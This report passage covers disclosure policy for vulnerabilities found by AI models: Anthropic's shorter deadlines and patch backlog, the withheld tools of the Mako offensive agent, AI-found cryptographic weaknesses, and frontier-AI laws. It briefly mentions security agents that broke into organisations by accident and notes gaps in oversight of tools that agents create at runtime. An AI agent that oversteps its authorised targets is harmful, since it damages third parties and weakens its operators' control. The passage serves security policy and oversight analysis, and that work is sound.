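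Anthropic has generally allowed 90 days before sharing details of a vulnerability, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets for reports made from 1 January 2027. The company will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, or once a patch appears, if that is sooner. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the target is seven days.

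For example, suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027:

- If the maintainer hasn't replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
- The deadline is 3 February, or 17 February if the maintainer is making progress and asks for an extension. Under the old policy it would have been 4 April.
- If the maintainer releases a patch on 24 January, Anthropic would normally wait until 23 February to publish full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

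A shorter deadline makes sense if other people's agents are likely to find the same flaw, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But maintainers are still far behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. That is double the share in May, but the number without a known patch had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic sent six or seven new reports for every patch. At the same rate of repair, the remaining vulnerabilities would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. (Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic.)

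Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It isn't clear whether this promise covers the scanning service that sent radare2's maintainer 372 reports in one email. Even with 45 days to fix them all, one person would have to average more than eight a day.

In June 2026, VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the company's 90-day limit without publication and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. It also found contradictions in the policy. The new version still has one statement that promises details as soon as a patch appears and another that promises a 30-day wait. These are consistent only if the first means a brief notice and the second a full explanation.

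Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. A flaw that only an agent has found doesn't trigger this duty, and hobby projects are mostly exempt.

### Withholding tools and methods

Narisetty and Kore originally planned to release Mako's tools and its attack on each application, but changed their minds after seeing the results. They argue that most of the web is protected by the skilled work an attack requires, and that publishing the tools would remove that barrier.

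Withholding Mako's tools denies attackers less than it first appears to, because a comparable agent, Strix, is already public. In the Mako paper's own comparison, Strix solved 100 of the 104 applications used to test Mako, without access to their source code. However, a ready-made tool that works in two turns is easier to misuse than an agent that has to work out the attack.

LaunchSafe also has a commercial reason for secrecy. It calls Mako its core proprietary technology and offers a private technical review to qualified partners and investors who sign a confidentiality agreement. It offers nothing similar to independent researchers, although an outside laboratory could test Mako on new targets and publish only the scores.

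Restricting information can also hurt other defenders, such as banks, because they can't protect themselves from weaknesses they don't know about. Before Anthropic relaxed its Glasswing rules, lawmakers in Washington raised concerns that limits on disclosure could hinder wider defensive efforts, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

A company can withhold details without asking for complete trust. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it published *cryptographic hashes* of many unpatched findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to find a different document with the same code. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the report was already written in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the finding is real or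 serious.

The strongest recent case for withholding concerns cryptography. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their own methods secret. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

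The usual disclosure process works badly for flaws in widely used algorithms. When a flaw is in one program, its maintainer can repair it, but thousands of products may use the same algorithm, and replacing it can take years. Publishing the attack method after 30 or 90 days would expose every product that hadn't switched. But if nobody names the algorithm, organisations can't tell which systems to replace first.

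Outside confirmation makes the secrecy easier to accept. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

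### Public rules for AI developers

Several new laws and agreements on the most capable models place duties mainly on the companies that develop the models, not on those that run agents.

| Rule | Duties relevant here | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
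| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | By 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The New York terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Illinois terms from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the White House deadline from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

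California's law would not cover most of the accidents that security agents have caused so far. It defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into three organisations and does little damage falls far below that level. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter because companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

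Audits could be more useful if auditors examined how agents store the tools they write, which tests a tool must pass before reuse, and who can remove one. Reading a company's framework and test results will teach an auditor about the model, but not about these tools. The White House accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so there is still time to include these checks.

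None of the rules in the table seems to mention runtime tool creation. The EU's code comes closest, because its list of capabilities that developers should consider includes tool use, self-improvement and modifying the environment in which the model runs. Industry guidance comes about as close. The 2026 list of top risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, has separate entries for tool misuse and for unexpected code execution, which includes code that the agent itself has generated. The list mainly covers containing such code when it runs, and has much less on tools that run safely when they are created and that other agents reuse much later.
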